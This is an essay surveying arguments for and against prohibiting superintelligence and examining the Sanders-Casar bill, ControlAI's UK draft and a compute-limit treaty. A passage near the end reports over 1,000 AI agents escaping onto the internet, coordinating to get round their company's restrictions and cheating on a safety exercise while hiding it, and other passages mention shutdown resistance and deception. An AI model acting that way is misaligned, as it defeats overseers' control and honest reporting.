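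In March 2026 the Future of Life Institute published the *Pro-Human AI Declaration*, which it attributes to a broad coalition. The declaration presents a choice between two paths. On the first, companies replace people in ever more roles and power collects in unaccountable institutions. On the second, trustworthy AI adds to what people can do and protects their dignity and liberty. People would face this choice even if superintelligence were certain never to kill anyone.

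LeCun expects breakthroughs to spread quickly, which is one reason to doubt that anyone would have a lasting advantage. If a dozen companies and countries have similar systems, none of them can dominate the rest and rule the world, but that would do little to protect the people living under each one.

A harder objection accepts that the advantage would be large and lasting. If control of superintelligence means lasting domination, a democracy has an urgent reason to build it before a dictatorship does. President Trump has often warned that the United States must stay ahead of China. The fear of concentrated power can therefore justify either a halt that binds everyone or a race, depending on whether rivals would keep to a halt. Opponents of a race can answer that winning it wouldn't remove the danger, because citizens of the winning democracy would have to trust their own leaders with a power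 that no voter or court could take back.

### Obedient machines and dispensable people

People can also lose power without anyone seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, David Krueger and four others, explains how this can happen.

"Gradual Disempowerment" (2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people's interests partly because they depend on people. Governments need citizens to pay taxes and staff the army, and companies need workers and customers. As AI gets cheaper and better, each company has a reason to replace its staff, and any company that refuses may lose out to one that doesn't. Governments come to rely on machines for revenue and security. People lose their wages, then their bargaining power and finally their influence over governments that no longer need them, even if every step is legal and popular and every machine does what its owner asks.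 The losses reinforce one another, since the owners of an automated economy can spend their profits on politics. States funded by oil offer a partial precedent, because a government that doesn't have to tax its citizens has less reason to listen to them.

Kulveit and his co-authors think the loss could become irreversible. It would then count as an existential catastrophe, even if nobody died of it.

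One answer is that people with obedient, very intelligent advisers would see this coming and vote to prevent it, for instance by taxing the machines' owners and sharing the proceeds. People can have political influence without a job, as pensioners do in many democracies, which treat them generously because they vote. The comparison is encouraging about the first years after mass automation but less so about later ones, because pensioners rely on courts, tax offices and armies staffed by working people, and in the *Gradual Disempowerment* scenario nobody would be staffing them.

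Part of the dispute about jobs is about values. Koçak and colleagues extracted arguments by Sam Altman and the investor Ray Dalio, among others, from podcast interviews. Both men expect AI to eliminate jobs. According to Koçak and colleagues, they differ on whether the gains will go to a few people and whether displaced workers will recover without government help. Evidence could settle those questions, but employment data can't settle their disagreement over whether the change is worth the instability. The guests were more optimistic about employment than about existential risk, with 66 of 120 conclusions about employment optimistic and 36 pessimistic.

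The argument also applies to AI far weaker than superintelligence. Millions of people could lose their jobs and bargaining power to AI that merely equals a competent office worker, and a ban on superintelligence would not prevent that. Anyone who opposes superintelligence for this reason should want limits on weaker systems too.

### A substitute for God

The Vatican's *Antiqua et nova* (2025), a note on artificial and human intelligence, contains the best-known religious objection. Some people who have lost touch with religion look to AI for meaning or fulfilment, which the note says only God can truly provide. Putting something people have made in God's place is idolatry, which scripture forbids. AI may be a more seductive idol than a statue because it can speak, or at least seems to. The note adds that people who worship AI are really worshipping humanity, which ends up enslaved to its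 own work.

The idolatry argument doesn't show that nobody should build superintelligence. Idolatry requires worship, and a researcher could build a superintelligence to cure cancer without worshipping it. The Vatican's note does not call for a ban on AGI, and it accepts that AI can serve the common good. A believer who opposes building superintelligence at all needs another premise, perhaps that people would inevitably defer to a machine wiser than they are about everything. That is a prediction about human behaviour, and it may be wrong. Christians also have a duty to heal the sick, which gives them a religious reason to want the cures superintelligence might discover.

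Pope Leo XIV has since asked for more than the 2025 note did. In May 2026 he launched his first encyclical, *Magnificent Humanity*, alongside Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic. The encyclical called for robust regulation of AI and a slowdown in its development, as Winfield reports in *Contradicting Trump, Pope Leo says artificial intelligence safety concerns not ‘fake news’*. Asking for a slowdown is still much milder than asking developers not to build superintelligence.

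The objection has a secular version, which is that people would be giving up responsibility for their own lives. The Vatican quotes the philosopher Nicholas Berdyaev, who thought it "unworthy to transfer responsibility from man to a machine". A humanist can agree with him without believing in God, and would say that people should govern themselves even if a superintelligence could do it better than any parliament, much as a colony may want independence even from a competent empire. An opponent will ask why a sick child should go without a cure so that adults can feel in charge, which is hard to answer for a humanist who rejects every use of superintelligence.

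Tests and forecasts can't resolve this disagreement. Koçak and colleagues found a smaller example when they compared Eugenia Kuyda, founder of the chatbot company Replika, with the neuroscientist Andrew Huberman. Huberman doubted that comfort from an artificial partner was the good Kuyda was trying to measure, though he didn't contest her measurements showing that AI companions had made people less lonely. Someone with the same kind of doubt about superintelligence won't change their mind because a safety test goes well.

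### Hype and distraction

Many people who oppose AI companies because of their power or their untested products also dismiss extinction risk as hype. They suspect that a warning about an all-powerful machine works as an advertisement, since it implies the company's technology is extraordinary. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* traces how companies such as OpenAI adopted the term AGI in the 2010s to describe a machine that would rival human intelligence, and later made it central to their marketing.

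Gebru has a more personal reason. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a public conversation with Torres, she recalled hearing an argument more than ten years earlier that the most important work in the world was preventing a superintelligence from wiping people out. The argument held that this was true even if the chance that it would want to was minuscule, because so many future lives were at stake. She found this ridiculous, but people who thought that way later came to fund and run leading AI companies, and she felt that they were preventing her from doing her own job. Torres describes the "doomers" and the "accelerationists", who want AI sooner, as two schools in one movement that share a vision of a technological utopia and differ mainly on how likely AGI is to kill everyone first.

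Torres's description fits Bostrom reasonably well, but not the pope or Bernie Sanders, who have no such utopia in mind. It also doesn't address how large the risk is, which a sceptic has to do separately. El Louadi (2025) does so in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, where he re-examines *AI 2027* and Yudkowsky and Soares's book and objects that both depend on an old chain of speculation from an intelligence explosion to superintelligence and then to lethal misalignment. It is fair to ask for evidence of each link. But he was writing in November 2025, and the acceleration that METR has since measured at Anthropic makes the first link look less speculative.

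The accusation of hype can also help the companies, since one that didn't want to slow down would benefit if the public believed it. Trump, a champion of the industry, has called fears of AI going rogue a "hoax". On 28 September 2026 (CNA, *Pope says concerns about AI 'should be taken seriously'*, 2026), a reporter raised catastrophic risks with Pope Leo. Leo replied that he was not in panic mode, but that the experts' concerns were not "fake news" spread for financial or other gain.

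Another objection is that talking about extinction takes attention away from harms AI is already doing. In 2023 a *Nature* editorial urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. The philosopher Huw Price replied in *Big bang, low bar* that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. That is a good reason to think about extinction, but doing so may still take attention away from present harms.

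*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the complaint on 10,800 people in three online experiments between February and June 2024. The first recruited 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third another 4,800 Americans. In each experiment, one group read five headlines, with opening sentences, about AI as a threat to human existence. Other groups read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not in style.

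Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years and how significant they would be. If talk of extinction distracts people from immediate harms, the participants who read about it should have become less worried about those harms. The table shows how much their ratings differed from the control group's.

| Rating | Scale | First experiment | Second | Third |
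|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28* | not asked | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | +0.18* | not asked | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

An asterisk marks a difference that remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses. The only sign of distraction is the fall of 0.42 in the perceived impact of immediate harms, which narrowly missed significance after the correction and did not recur in the larger third experiment. In that experiment, participants in every group also thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

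This is decent evidence that a few headlines about extinction don't make readers care less about bias or lost jobs. Zvi Mowshowitz goes further in *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, writing that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". The experiments don't support a claim that strong. Survey respondents can rate every harm highly, but parliaments have limited time and charities have limited money, and the critics are mostly complaining about how that time and money are used. The experiments also measured the effect of one short reading, not of years of coverage. By 2024 the control group had presumably seen plenty of extinction headlines already, so any lasting distraction could have affected every group equally. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense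 of present ones.

To test the critics' main claim, researchers would need to check whether grants, laws and investigations concerning present harms declined as talk of extinction grew.

### Opposing what one thinks impossible

Gebru and Torres call AGI an imagined system, and the Vatican denies in its note that AI can have many of the capacities specific to human life. A reviewer in Commonweal, a Catholic magazine, read the note as an attempt to temper both hopes and fears about human-level AI. It may seem odd to campaign against something one doesn't expect anyone to succeed in making.

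Even if god-like AI is impossible, companies are trying to build it, and a person can oppose the attempt because of the resources it uses, especially if these are a large part of the world's investment. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, the web page on which Gebru's institute DAIR introduces the paper, mocks Altman's figure of seven trillion dollars as the price of AGI. The Vatican points to the energy and water that present models consume. A failed attempt would also produce many lesser systems, which companies could use for surveillance or to cut wages.

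The religious objection is the easiest to hold while believing that god-like AI is impossible. In the psalm that the Vatican quotes, idols have mouths but do not speak. Their makers were wrong to worship them partly because the idols could do nothing.

But a person who thinks superintelligence is impossible can't object to what the finished machine would do, such as give its owners unlimited power. They also shouldn't expect much from a ban on superintelligence, since they think it will never exist anyway. They have more reason to support limits on data collection, electricity use or the size of training runs. They would have less reason to object to attempts to build superintelligence if those attempts became cheap and clean.

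People who dismiss the risk of extinction as science fiction have to decide how sure they are. Suppose someone is 95% confident that nobody will ever build superintelligence, but thinks it would carry a 20% risk of extinction if somebody did. The overall risk is then 1%, which is much too high to dismiss.

### Where the arguments join and where they clash

Someone who accepts several of these arguments needs only one of them to be right. If they gave each of three arguments a 40% chance of being sound and sufficient, and the three were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 78%. The arguments are not fully independent, because those from extinction and concentrated power both assume that people can build something far more capable than themselves. Having several arguments still makes the case against building stronger than having one, although reasons in favour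 of building can accumulate in the same way.

The arguments about power and disempowerment also apply if everyone survives, a case the extinction argument does not cover. Suppose, in Bostrom's simplest model, that a tenth of successful launches led to a tyranny as bad to live under as the other outcomes were good. The risk of extinction that people should accept, on his measure, would fall only from about 97% to 96%. If half of successful launches led to such a tyranny, the good and bad years would cancel out, and even a tiny risk of extinction would be too much. The prospect of tyranny therefore changes the result only for someone who thinks it quite likely, or much worse than the good outcomes are good.

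Campaigners have a practical reason to combine the arguments. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report that campaigns about existential risk have not produced lasting public mobilisation. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and see no connection between the story and their own lives. Concern rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. The 2025 statement, which attracted a politically and religiously mixed coalition, also appeals to several of these concerns.

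The table compares the arguments on two points that can divide such a coalition.

| Argument | Must superintelligence be possible? | Would proof of human control answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Yes | Largely, though people could still use it to kill |
| No specification to test | No | Yes, if the proof covered every use |
| Concentrated power | Yes, in its strongest form | No, control is what makes the owner powerful |
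| Gradual disempowerment | No, weaker AI could be enough | No |
| A substitute for God | No | No |

Alignment research lowers the risk that a superintelligence will ignore its instructions and kill everyone. But a machine that reliably follows instructions is also more useful to a would-be dictator. Even if people who fear extinction welcome progress in this research, those who fear concentrated power will want to know whose instructions the machine will follow.

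People worried about extinction and people worried about concentrated power also disagree about who should be in charge of preventing disaster. To someone worried about extinction, a few closely watched developers are safer than many careless ones. Ian Hogarth's Island proposal is an extreme case that would put all work on God-like AI in one isolated facility. If the project succeeded, whoever ran the facility would have sole control of the most powerful machine in history. Someone worried about power might prefer many competing developers or freely available models, but either would make a dangerous system much harder to stop.

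Plans to prevent anyone from building superintelligence have a milder form of the same problem. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposes barring AGI and superintelligence while building many other kinds of AI. Under his plan, an agency could lower the legal limit on computing power if better algorithms made smaller systems dangerous, or raise it if developers could offer something like provable guarantees of safety. Aguirre accepts that concentration of power is "a real concern".

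An agency that only stops others from building superintelligence has much less power than one that builds it. It would have inspectors and the right to shut down a data centre, but no superhuman adviser. It could still favour some countries over others, or abuse its access to company secrets. Someone who fears both extinction and tyranny could accept such an agency if it answered to many governments and had no right to train large models of its own. But the more governments share control, the longer they may take to agree to tighten the limit on training when a new algorithm makes the existing limit unsafe.

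## Never, not yet, and where the line is drawn

People who say that nobody should build superintelligence may mean never, or only not yet. A law based on either view would have to define what it forbids, which is difficult because superintelligence doesn't exist. Since October 2025, campaigners, legislators and researchers have published several texts that would prohibit it, but these differ on how long the prohibition should last and what it should cover.

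### Permanent bans, conditional bans and delays

A permanent ban has no end condition. A conditional ban lasts until stated conditions hold, such as proof of safety. A delay ends after a fixed time, whatever has happened by then. In its 2023 letter, for example, the Future of Life Institute asked for a six-month delay.

Any parliament can repeal its own laws, so even a permanent ban can end, but people who want to build superintelligence must first persuade legislators to change the law. Under a conditional ban, they must meet the conditions instead. When a delay runs out, they can start building, and their opponents must persuade legislators to act again.

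Whether a person should want a permanent or a conditional ban on superintelligence depends on why they object to it. If their only objection is that nobody can control a superintelligence, a conditional ban is enough, because solving the control problem would remove the objection. Someone who thinks people should govern themselves even if a machine could do it better would still object after that, so a permanent ban suits that view.

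The best-known advocates of a halt seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes its claim only about superintelligence built with anything like current techniques and understanding, though the title sounds like a case for a permanent ban. Yudkowsky has long hoped that people will one day build superintelligence safely, perhaps after making themselves more intelligent. Scher and colleagues, at the same institute, call their draft treaty an agreement against "premature" creation. They expect a halt to last perhaps decades, and they want superintelligence to benefit humanity "when eventually developed".

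Scher and colleagues accept that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but they aren't confident it would be enough. Nobody knows how hard alignment is, so they would prepare for a long halt and let governments shorten it if the problem proves easier than they fear.

### Who decides when the conditions hold

The 2025 statement calls for a prohibition on superintelligence that stays in place until two conditions hold. The first is a "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably", and the second is "strong public buy-in".

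To meet the first condition, scientists would have to agree that superintelligence *will* be done safely, not just that it can be. That depends on the competence and honesty of whoever is about to build it, as well as on theory. The statement only rules out lifting the prohibition before both conditions hold, so a signatory could still object for some other reason after they are met.

The statement doesn't specify who would judge whether there is a scientific consensus, and different judges could reach different verdicts. A survey of AI researchers would include many people who have never studied loss of control, and most of the experts in Severin Field's survey had not heard of instrumental convergence. A panel of specialists would know more, but many specialists work for companies that want to build superintelligence, and many of the rest have campaigned against it for years. It also matters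 how broad the consensus has to be. If 90% of researchers thought a project safe and the other 10% expected it to kill everyone, most people would call that a broad consensus, but few would board an aircraft that 10% of engineers expected to crash. Governments would do well to decide who judges, and what majority is required, before anyone knows the outcome.

Public buy-in raises similar questions. The public could mean the citizens of the developer's country or everyone the system might kill. The second definition would require something like Häggström's solid majority of the world's population. An opinion poll, a referendum and a vote in parliament could each give a different answer. Companies would also have a strong incentive to spend heavily on persuading people, perhaps with the help of AI. And the public could not reverse its decision later if no one could control the superintelligence.

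Still, the second condition would keep the prohibition in force if scientists had solved the control problem but most people didn't want to lose their jobs or influence. Public enthusiasm wouldn't be enough to lift it either if scientists thought the project unsafe.

Perhaps nobody will ever meet these conditions. Yampolskiy thinks permanent control of superintelligence is impossible, so he presumably expects that scientists will never reach an honest consensus that it is safe, and that a conditional ban would last forever. Stuart Russell, who signed the statement, described it in Hardin as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", but a demand for adequate safety measures.

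Russell is right that a condition nobody has met is different from a permanent ban. Regulators require proof that a new drug works before a company may sell it. If no company has such proof for a certain disease, patients have no approved drug, but regulators haven't forbidden a cure. If the condition for building superintelligence were met, Russell would have to drop this objection, whereas a supporter of a permanent ban would not.

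However, the difference may matter little to people alive now. If there is a 2% chance each year that both conditions are met, the average wait is 50 years, and the ban has a 36% chance of lasting longer than that. If the yearly chance is 0.2%, the ban has a 90% chance of lasting at least 50 years, and most people now alive would never see it end.

A condition can also be so strict that it amounts to a permanent ban. Yoshua Bengio's comment in the same announcement suggests that scientists must learn to design systems "fundamentally incapable of harming people", whether through misalignment or malicious use. Hardly any useful tool meets that standard, and a superintelligence that could design medicines could presumably also design poisons. If lifting the prohibition required a consensus that harm was impossible, rather than very unlikely, the prohibition would probably never end.

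### A coalition for now, and a poll

More than 50,000 people had signed the statement when the Center for AI Safety described it in its newsletter. They include Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. Other signatories include Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff; the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim; Prince Harry and Meghan; the musician will.i.am; an adviser to the pope on AI; and five Nobel laureates.

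These people don't all want the same thing in the long run. Bengio appears to mean "not yet", since his comment is about how "to safely advance toward superintelligence". The actor Stephen Fry and Moore sound much closer to "never". Fry calls superintelligence "a frontier too far", and Moore considers creating it immoral as well as dangerous and unnecessary. Both views support a prohibition today, so these people can campaign together. Their disagreement would divide them only if scientists came close to meeting the first condition.

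Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, objected that the statement gives no details of how a prohibition would work and that enforcing one would be difficult. The blogger Scott Alexander replied that a public consensus encourages people to work out the details. Both had a point, since detailed drafts followed within a year but no government has adopted any.

The Future of Life Institute published a poll of 2,000 American adults alongside the statement. In it, 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73% supported robust regulation, and only 5% supported the current unregulated development. The Center for AI Safety describes the 64% as opposed to superintelligence "at least until" someone proves it safe, so that group seems to include people who would never allow it.

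Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That overstates the result, because the 95% includes people who want a regulated race or have no opinion, and leaves out only the 5% who like the current lack of rules. The 64% figure is better evidence, but a question that mentioned delayed cures or a Chinese lead might get a different answer. The poll is good evidence that most Americans want proof of safety first, but much weaker evidence that they would support a particular law once they had heard its drawbacks.

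### The Sanders-Casar bill

Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and unveiled it on 23 September. According to the announcement from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the bill would ban superintelligence permanently and pause other advanced AI development until a new regulator has written safety rules.

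Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines a system as a superintelligence if its abilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" in a broad range of domains or tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to reach that level. The definition also covers any system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

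A new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence would enforce the ban with help from a board of scientific advisers. The department would monitor leading systems at every stage, oversee the removal of dangerous abilities such as resisting shutdown, and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Companies would have to submit plans before developing a system and get approval before releasing it to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

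People who broke or evaded these rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which according to Common Dreams means losing the right to do business.

Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill. One, Google DeepMind software engineer Swante Scholz, said that a ban would be a positive change "for the foreseeable future", which supports a long ban rather than a permanent one. ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) said the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Even the head of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously, preferred a "more measured approach".

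### The Sobel bill

In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced his Artificial Superintelligence Bill on 8 September 2026 under the Ten Minute Rule, which gives a backbencher a few minutes to make the case for a new law. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reports that the campaign group ControlAI drafted the bill.

ControlAI's draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence as any AI system that could seriously damage the country's security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the government, the armed forces, the intelligence services or the police. The definition doesn't mention human intelligence, and it applies whether or not anyone controls the system. A machine that obeyed its owner perfectly would still be illegal if it could defeat the police for him. The draft therefore addresses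 the fear of concentrated power as well as loss of control.

Since such a system might be hard to stop once it existed, the draft also restricts what might lead to one. Suppliers of large amounts of computing power would have to record who uses it. Developers would have to take precautions against making their systems better at attacking computers, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technologies. Using AI systems to do much of AI research without people approving each stage would be a crime in itself.

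The maximum sentence for developing a superintelligence would be life imprisonment. A company could be fined up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. Neither good intentions nor compliance with a voluntary code would be a defence. Inspectors could test a company's systems without letting the company watch. Ministers would have to seek a worldwide prohibition and host or co-host an international meeting on the subject every six months. The draft contains no condition for lifting the ban, so it is formally permanent.

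On 11 September more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, in support of the bill. *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban* (Stan, 2026) reports that 15 of them were former ministers and that they also asked Burnham to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to pursue a treaty. The government refused, saying the bill was not the right approach. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the government was still open to narrower measures against risks to national security.

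The bill's second reading, normally the first full debate, was due on Friday 13 November. UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) listed it twelfth among 28 private members' bills for that day, when MPs have about five hours for such bills. MPs rarely get past the first few, and a bill they don't reach can go forward only if nobody objects. Parallel Parliament, a website that tracks British legislation, notes that bills without a high place on the list are unlikely to progress. The bill therefore had almost no chance of a debate that day. Its main use so far has been to put a detailed proposal and the government's refusal on the record.

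### The draft treaty

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues published their treaty as an example of how the prohibition in the 2025 statement could work in practice. The treaty limits how much computation developers may use for training, so it doesn't require anyone to recognise a superintelligence.

| Size of training run, in arithmetic operations | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No approval or monitoring |
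| From 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

To enforce these limits, governments would have to find the world's AI chips. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips by tracing sales, watching electricity use and listening to whistleblowers. Inspectors would track new chips from the few factories that make them. They would also visit data centres to check that the chips were running existing models, which would remain legal, and not training new ones.

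The treaty would also forbid research that advances general AI or makes violations harder to detect. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such work, so governments could monitor it through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering. Safe systems for particular uses, such as self-driving cars, would be exempt.

The United States and China would lead the coalition through an executive council that could later admit other powers. Governments might lift the restrictions once alignment researchers had years of demonstrated success and agreed that their methods would work on superintelligence. Lifting them would also require strong controls on misuse and a single, globally monitored project to build superintelligence. The conditions do not include public buy-in, although the treaty is meant to put the 2025 statement into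 practice.

Besides the lost benefits and the cost to industry, Scher and colleagues concede that the United States would give up its lead, that inspections could leak secrets and that officials might abuse their new powers. They call restricting research "normally a bad idea".

Part of the plan may already be out of date. Scher and colleagues wrote that once AI could substantially automate AI research, governments would have to control how people run existing models as well as how they train new ones. METR judged in 2026 that Anthropic's mid-July models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. A treaty signed now would probably need the more intrusive controls that the draft was meant to avoid.

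### Three hard cases

A definition can fail by covering systems it shouldn't or by missing the danger it was written to address. The table applies the four texts to a current frontier model that matches people in many fields, a mathematics system better than any mathematician, and a large team of AI agents, none of which is individually superintelligent.

| Text | Current frontier model | Superhuman mathematics system | Large team of agents |
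|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 statement | Not covered | Not covered | Unclear whether the team is one system |
| Sanders-Casar bill | Probably covered | Probably not covered | Covered if it could disempower humanity |
| ControlAI's draft for Sobel | Covered only if it could defeat the state | Covered only if, for example, it could break government codes | Covered if the team could defeat the state |
| Scher and colleagues' treaty | May stay in use, but nobody may train another that large | Prohibited if its training exceeds the limit | Allowed if it runs existing models on monitored chips |

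The frontier model is the most awkward case for Sanders and Casar's bill, because the bill's summary says "match or exceed human cognitive performance" without specifying which humans. In the House of Lords in January 2026, Lord Tarassenko recommended a Google DeepMind scale with five levels of ability. According to Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI Debate* (2026), level 1 corresponds to an unskilled person and level 5 means outperforming everyone. The summary's wording could apply from any of these levels upwards.

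If matching an ordinary adult is enough, the definition almost certainly covers systems that people already use. Today's best models are weak at some things, but the definition requires only "a broad range" of domains or tasks. A model that writes software, translates and answers medical questions as well as most people meets that requirement.

The sponsors can hardly have intended this. Casar said that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and there would be little point in temporarily pausing advanced AI if the permanent ban already covered it. The announcement also uses a narrower description, "surpass human intelligence". Deleting "match or" would help but would not be enough, because many systems already exceed the average person in many fields. To exclude existing models, the definition would have to require something closer to outperforming the best people at nearly everything,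 as the 2025 statement does.

The mathematics system is harmless under most of these definitions because its ability is narrow. But if its makers built it by training a very large general model, the treaty would forbid it however safe it was. The treaty's exemption for specialised systems applies to research and doesn't clearly lift the limit on computation.

The team of agents causes the opposite problem, and such a team attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. According to Sanders's office, more than 1,000 OpenAI agents found a way onto the internet, exchanged tens of thousands of messages and worked together to get around the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) adds that the agents were looking for the answers to an assignment in a safety exercise and tried to hide their cheating. As far as anyone knows,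 none of these agents was superintelligent, but Bostrom's *Superintelligence* describes a collective form, in which many lesser minds together far outperform any existing group of people.

A limit on training does nothing about a dangerous team of AI agents if its members are existing models. ControlAI's definition deals with this case better, because a thousand agents that can together cripple a police force are as dangerous as a single agent that can. A prosecutor would still have to show who developed the dangerous system. It might be the company that trained the model or a customer who connected a thousand copies of it.

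### Vague definitions and arbitrary numbers

In January 2026 Baroness Lloyd of Effra, a British minister, told the Lords that experts still debated what superintelligence means (Parallel Parliament, 2026). That is a fair objection to a law that could send people to prison, because researchers need to know in advance what they may not do. Judges can draw on centuries of cases to interpret vague words in existing laws, such as "reckless", but there are no cases about superintelligence.

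Another weakness of definitions based on what a system could do to humanity or the state is that nobody can safely test whether a system could overthrow a government. Proof might come only when it was too late to prosecute anyone. Both bills therefore also rely on warning signs. Sanders and Casar's list of "superintelligence precursor characteristics" includes helping to design weapons of mass destruction, deceiving people and modifying the system's own functions. Existing models can deceive people, so the list may cover even more of today's AI than the main definition does. ControlAI's list would cause trouble for computer security firms, because a model that learns to find weaknesses in a client's network also learns how to attack a stranger's.

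The alternative is a precise number that stands in for what people care about. Peers debating a moratorium on superintelligence that month (Parallel Parliament, 2026) had a British precedent. In 1984 a committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended banning experiments on human embryos more than 14 days after fertilisation, and Parliament later made this law. The committee could have chosen a slightly different number, but any laboratory can count days. For decades nobody could keep an embryo alive in a dish that long, so the rule barely restricted research. Researchers came close in 2016, and some scientists have since asked for a later limit.

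A limit on computation has the same advantage, since inspectors can measure it. But it is a worse proxy, because a training run of 10²⁴ operations produces a more capable system every year, while a 14-day embryo is much the same today as it was in 1984. Legislators could combine a computation limit with a description of dangerous abilities, using the limit to decide which projects need permission and the description to decide which ones get it. They would have to revise the limit regularly.

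### Better algorithms

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After *n* years, a system that now takes 10²⁴ operations to train would take only

10²⁴ / 3ⁿ

At that rate, it would fall below 10²² in a little over four years, and developers could then train it without telling anyone.

The limit on unmonitored chips would weaken in the same way. An H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, though developers might achieve half of that in practice. Sixteen hidden chips would then need about four years to complete a run of 10²⁴ operations, slow enough to be a modest worry. After two years of improvements in algorithms, the same chips could produce an equally capable system in about five months. Algorithms can also improve in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models,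 cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven when it appeared.

This is why Scher and colleagues want to restrict research as well. Their reasoning is sound, but that part of the treaty would be the hardest to enforce. A data centre is easier to detect because it uses a lot of electricity and stays in one place, while a researcher can work out a better algorithm at home. As long as only people can do this research, governments could interview the few thousand who have the right skills. Once existing models can do it too, anyone allowed to run those models on enough chips could break the rule, and inspectors would have to check what the chips were computing, not just whether they were training a model.

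### Countries that refuse

Each of the two bills would bind developers in only one country. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. He answered that no other industry relies on voluntary commitments based on companies' own tolerance for risk. That is a good argument against letting companies regulate themselves, but it doesn't address the fear that China would overtake the United States during the pause. The bill addresses that fear through its instruction to seek agreements with other countries.

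President Trump showed no enthusiasm for such agreements. Speaking at the United Nations the day before Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill, he repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI and said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". (He had adopted "superintelligence" as his word for AI, so he may not have meant the systems that the bill would ban.)

Scher and colleagues think that the United States and China together could bring in nearly every other country by offering security and access to permitted AI, and by threatening sanctions. If a country still tried to build superintelligence, the coalition would first cut off its supply of chips and could then use other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the work, presumably including sabotage or military force. Attacking a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons could start a nuclear war, which the 2023 statement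 ranks alongside extinction from AI.

The coalition would have more time to find a peaceful solution if no large stocks of chips existed. Scher and colleagues estimate that a country starting without chips or factories might need a decade or more to build the necessary infrastructure. Their treaty would let countries keep their chips so that people could go on using today's AI, but a country that decided to break the agreement could then move much faster. They regard this as a compromise and admit they may have struck the wrong balance.

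### The danger of tyranny

A government that knows where every large group of chips is, and what thousands of researchers are working on, could use that knowledge against its critics. Scher and colleagues reply that superintelligence would be a greater threat to freedom, since an obedient one might leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology in history. They also note that governments already inspect nuclear facilities, restrict the publication of nuclear research and conduct extensive surveillance. Narrow legal powers and shared international control could reduce the danger of abuse.

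How convincing this is depends on when superintelligence would arrive without a ban. If it is two years away, as Jurkovic thinks it could well be, an inspectorate is plainly less dangerous than superintelligence. If it is fifty years away, people would accept decades of surveillance to prevent something that was not about to happen.

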